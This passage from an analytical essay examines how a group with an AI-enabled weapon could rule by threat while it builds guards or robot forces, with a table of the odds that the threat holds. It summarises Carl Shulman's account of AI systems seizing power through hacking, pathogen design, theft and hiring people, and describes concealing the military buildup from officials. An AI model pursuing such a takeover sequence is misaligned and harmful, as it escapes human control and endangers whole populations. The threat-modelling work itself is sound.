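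A group that has already built its weapons, such as drones, can still use them after it loses its AI monopoly. But other people's AI can help engineers find the hidden access that a cyber threat depends on, or help scientists work on a vaccine against a biological weapon. It can also help other groups make threats of their own. Obeying the first group doesn't protect a government from the others, so the government has less reason to obey it.

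### Using threats to buy time

A group that understood these problems might not try to rule by threat for long. It could use the first months of obedience to acquire the police force it needed for physical control.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the researcher describes a similar sequence for AI systems trying to seize power from humans. At first they would favour methods that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as hacking and designing pathogens. They could steal money and hire people to act for them, and later gain control of robots, factories or human institutions. Shulman doubts that anyone could build a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. A group that controlled a government wouldn't have to steal, because the government could provide a budget, land, weapons and legal permission to recruit.

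The group could begin with small demands that a frightened cabinet might accept, such as an end to investigations and a licence for its own armed security company. It could then ask for large contracts and for police powers for its guards. With a few thousand well-paid guards, it could arrest one official and leave his colleagues alone, and so punish minor offences proportionately, which it could not do with the weapon alone. Its rule would then look much like an ordinary dictatorship's, except that it would also have the weapon in reserve.

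Building a police force of robots would probably take longer. Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, summarises a possible shortcut suggested by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Existing car factories would switch to making robots, as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Until the robots could do the assembly themselves, AI far better than any human engineer could coach unskilled workers through each step over their phones. The plan depends on AI that nobody is known to have and on workers following its instructions.

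The time needed matters because the threat has to last until the new force is ready. The table shows the chance that it does, for two invented levels of yearly risk. This risk covers everything that could end the threat, including a leak, a better defence, a successful raid or a split within the group.

| Time needed to build the force | Chance the threat holds, at a 20% yearly risk | Chance at a 50% yearly risk |
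|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 71% |
| 2 years | 64% | 25% |
| 5 years | 33% | 3% |

A group that could recruit loyal guards within six months would have a fair chance even at the higher yearly risk, but one that had to wait five years for robots would probably fail even at the lower risk. The yearly risk would probably rise while the group built its private army, because an army is hard to hide and gives other states a reason to act before it is finished.

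Ministers could see the danger too, because each guard the group hires makes them less necessary and a promise to leave them in office less believable. If they are going to refuse, they have reason to do so early. The group could try to prevent this by offering them good positions in the new regime, or by presenting each step as ordinary defence spending so that they don't realise how far the group has gone until it is too late.

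The construction would depend on the people with the most reason to obstruct it. Officials could delay permits, engineers could build faulty machines, and suppliers could send the wrong parts, and the group would have no suitable way to punish them. Guards who worked only for pay might accept a better offer from the government, and once armed they could arrest the group's leaders or take power themselves. The group could avoid depending on guards by waiting for robots, but then its original threat would have to remain effective for longer.
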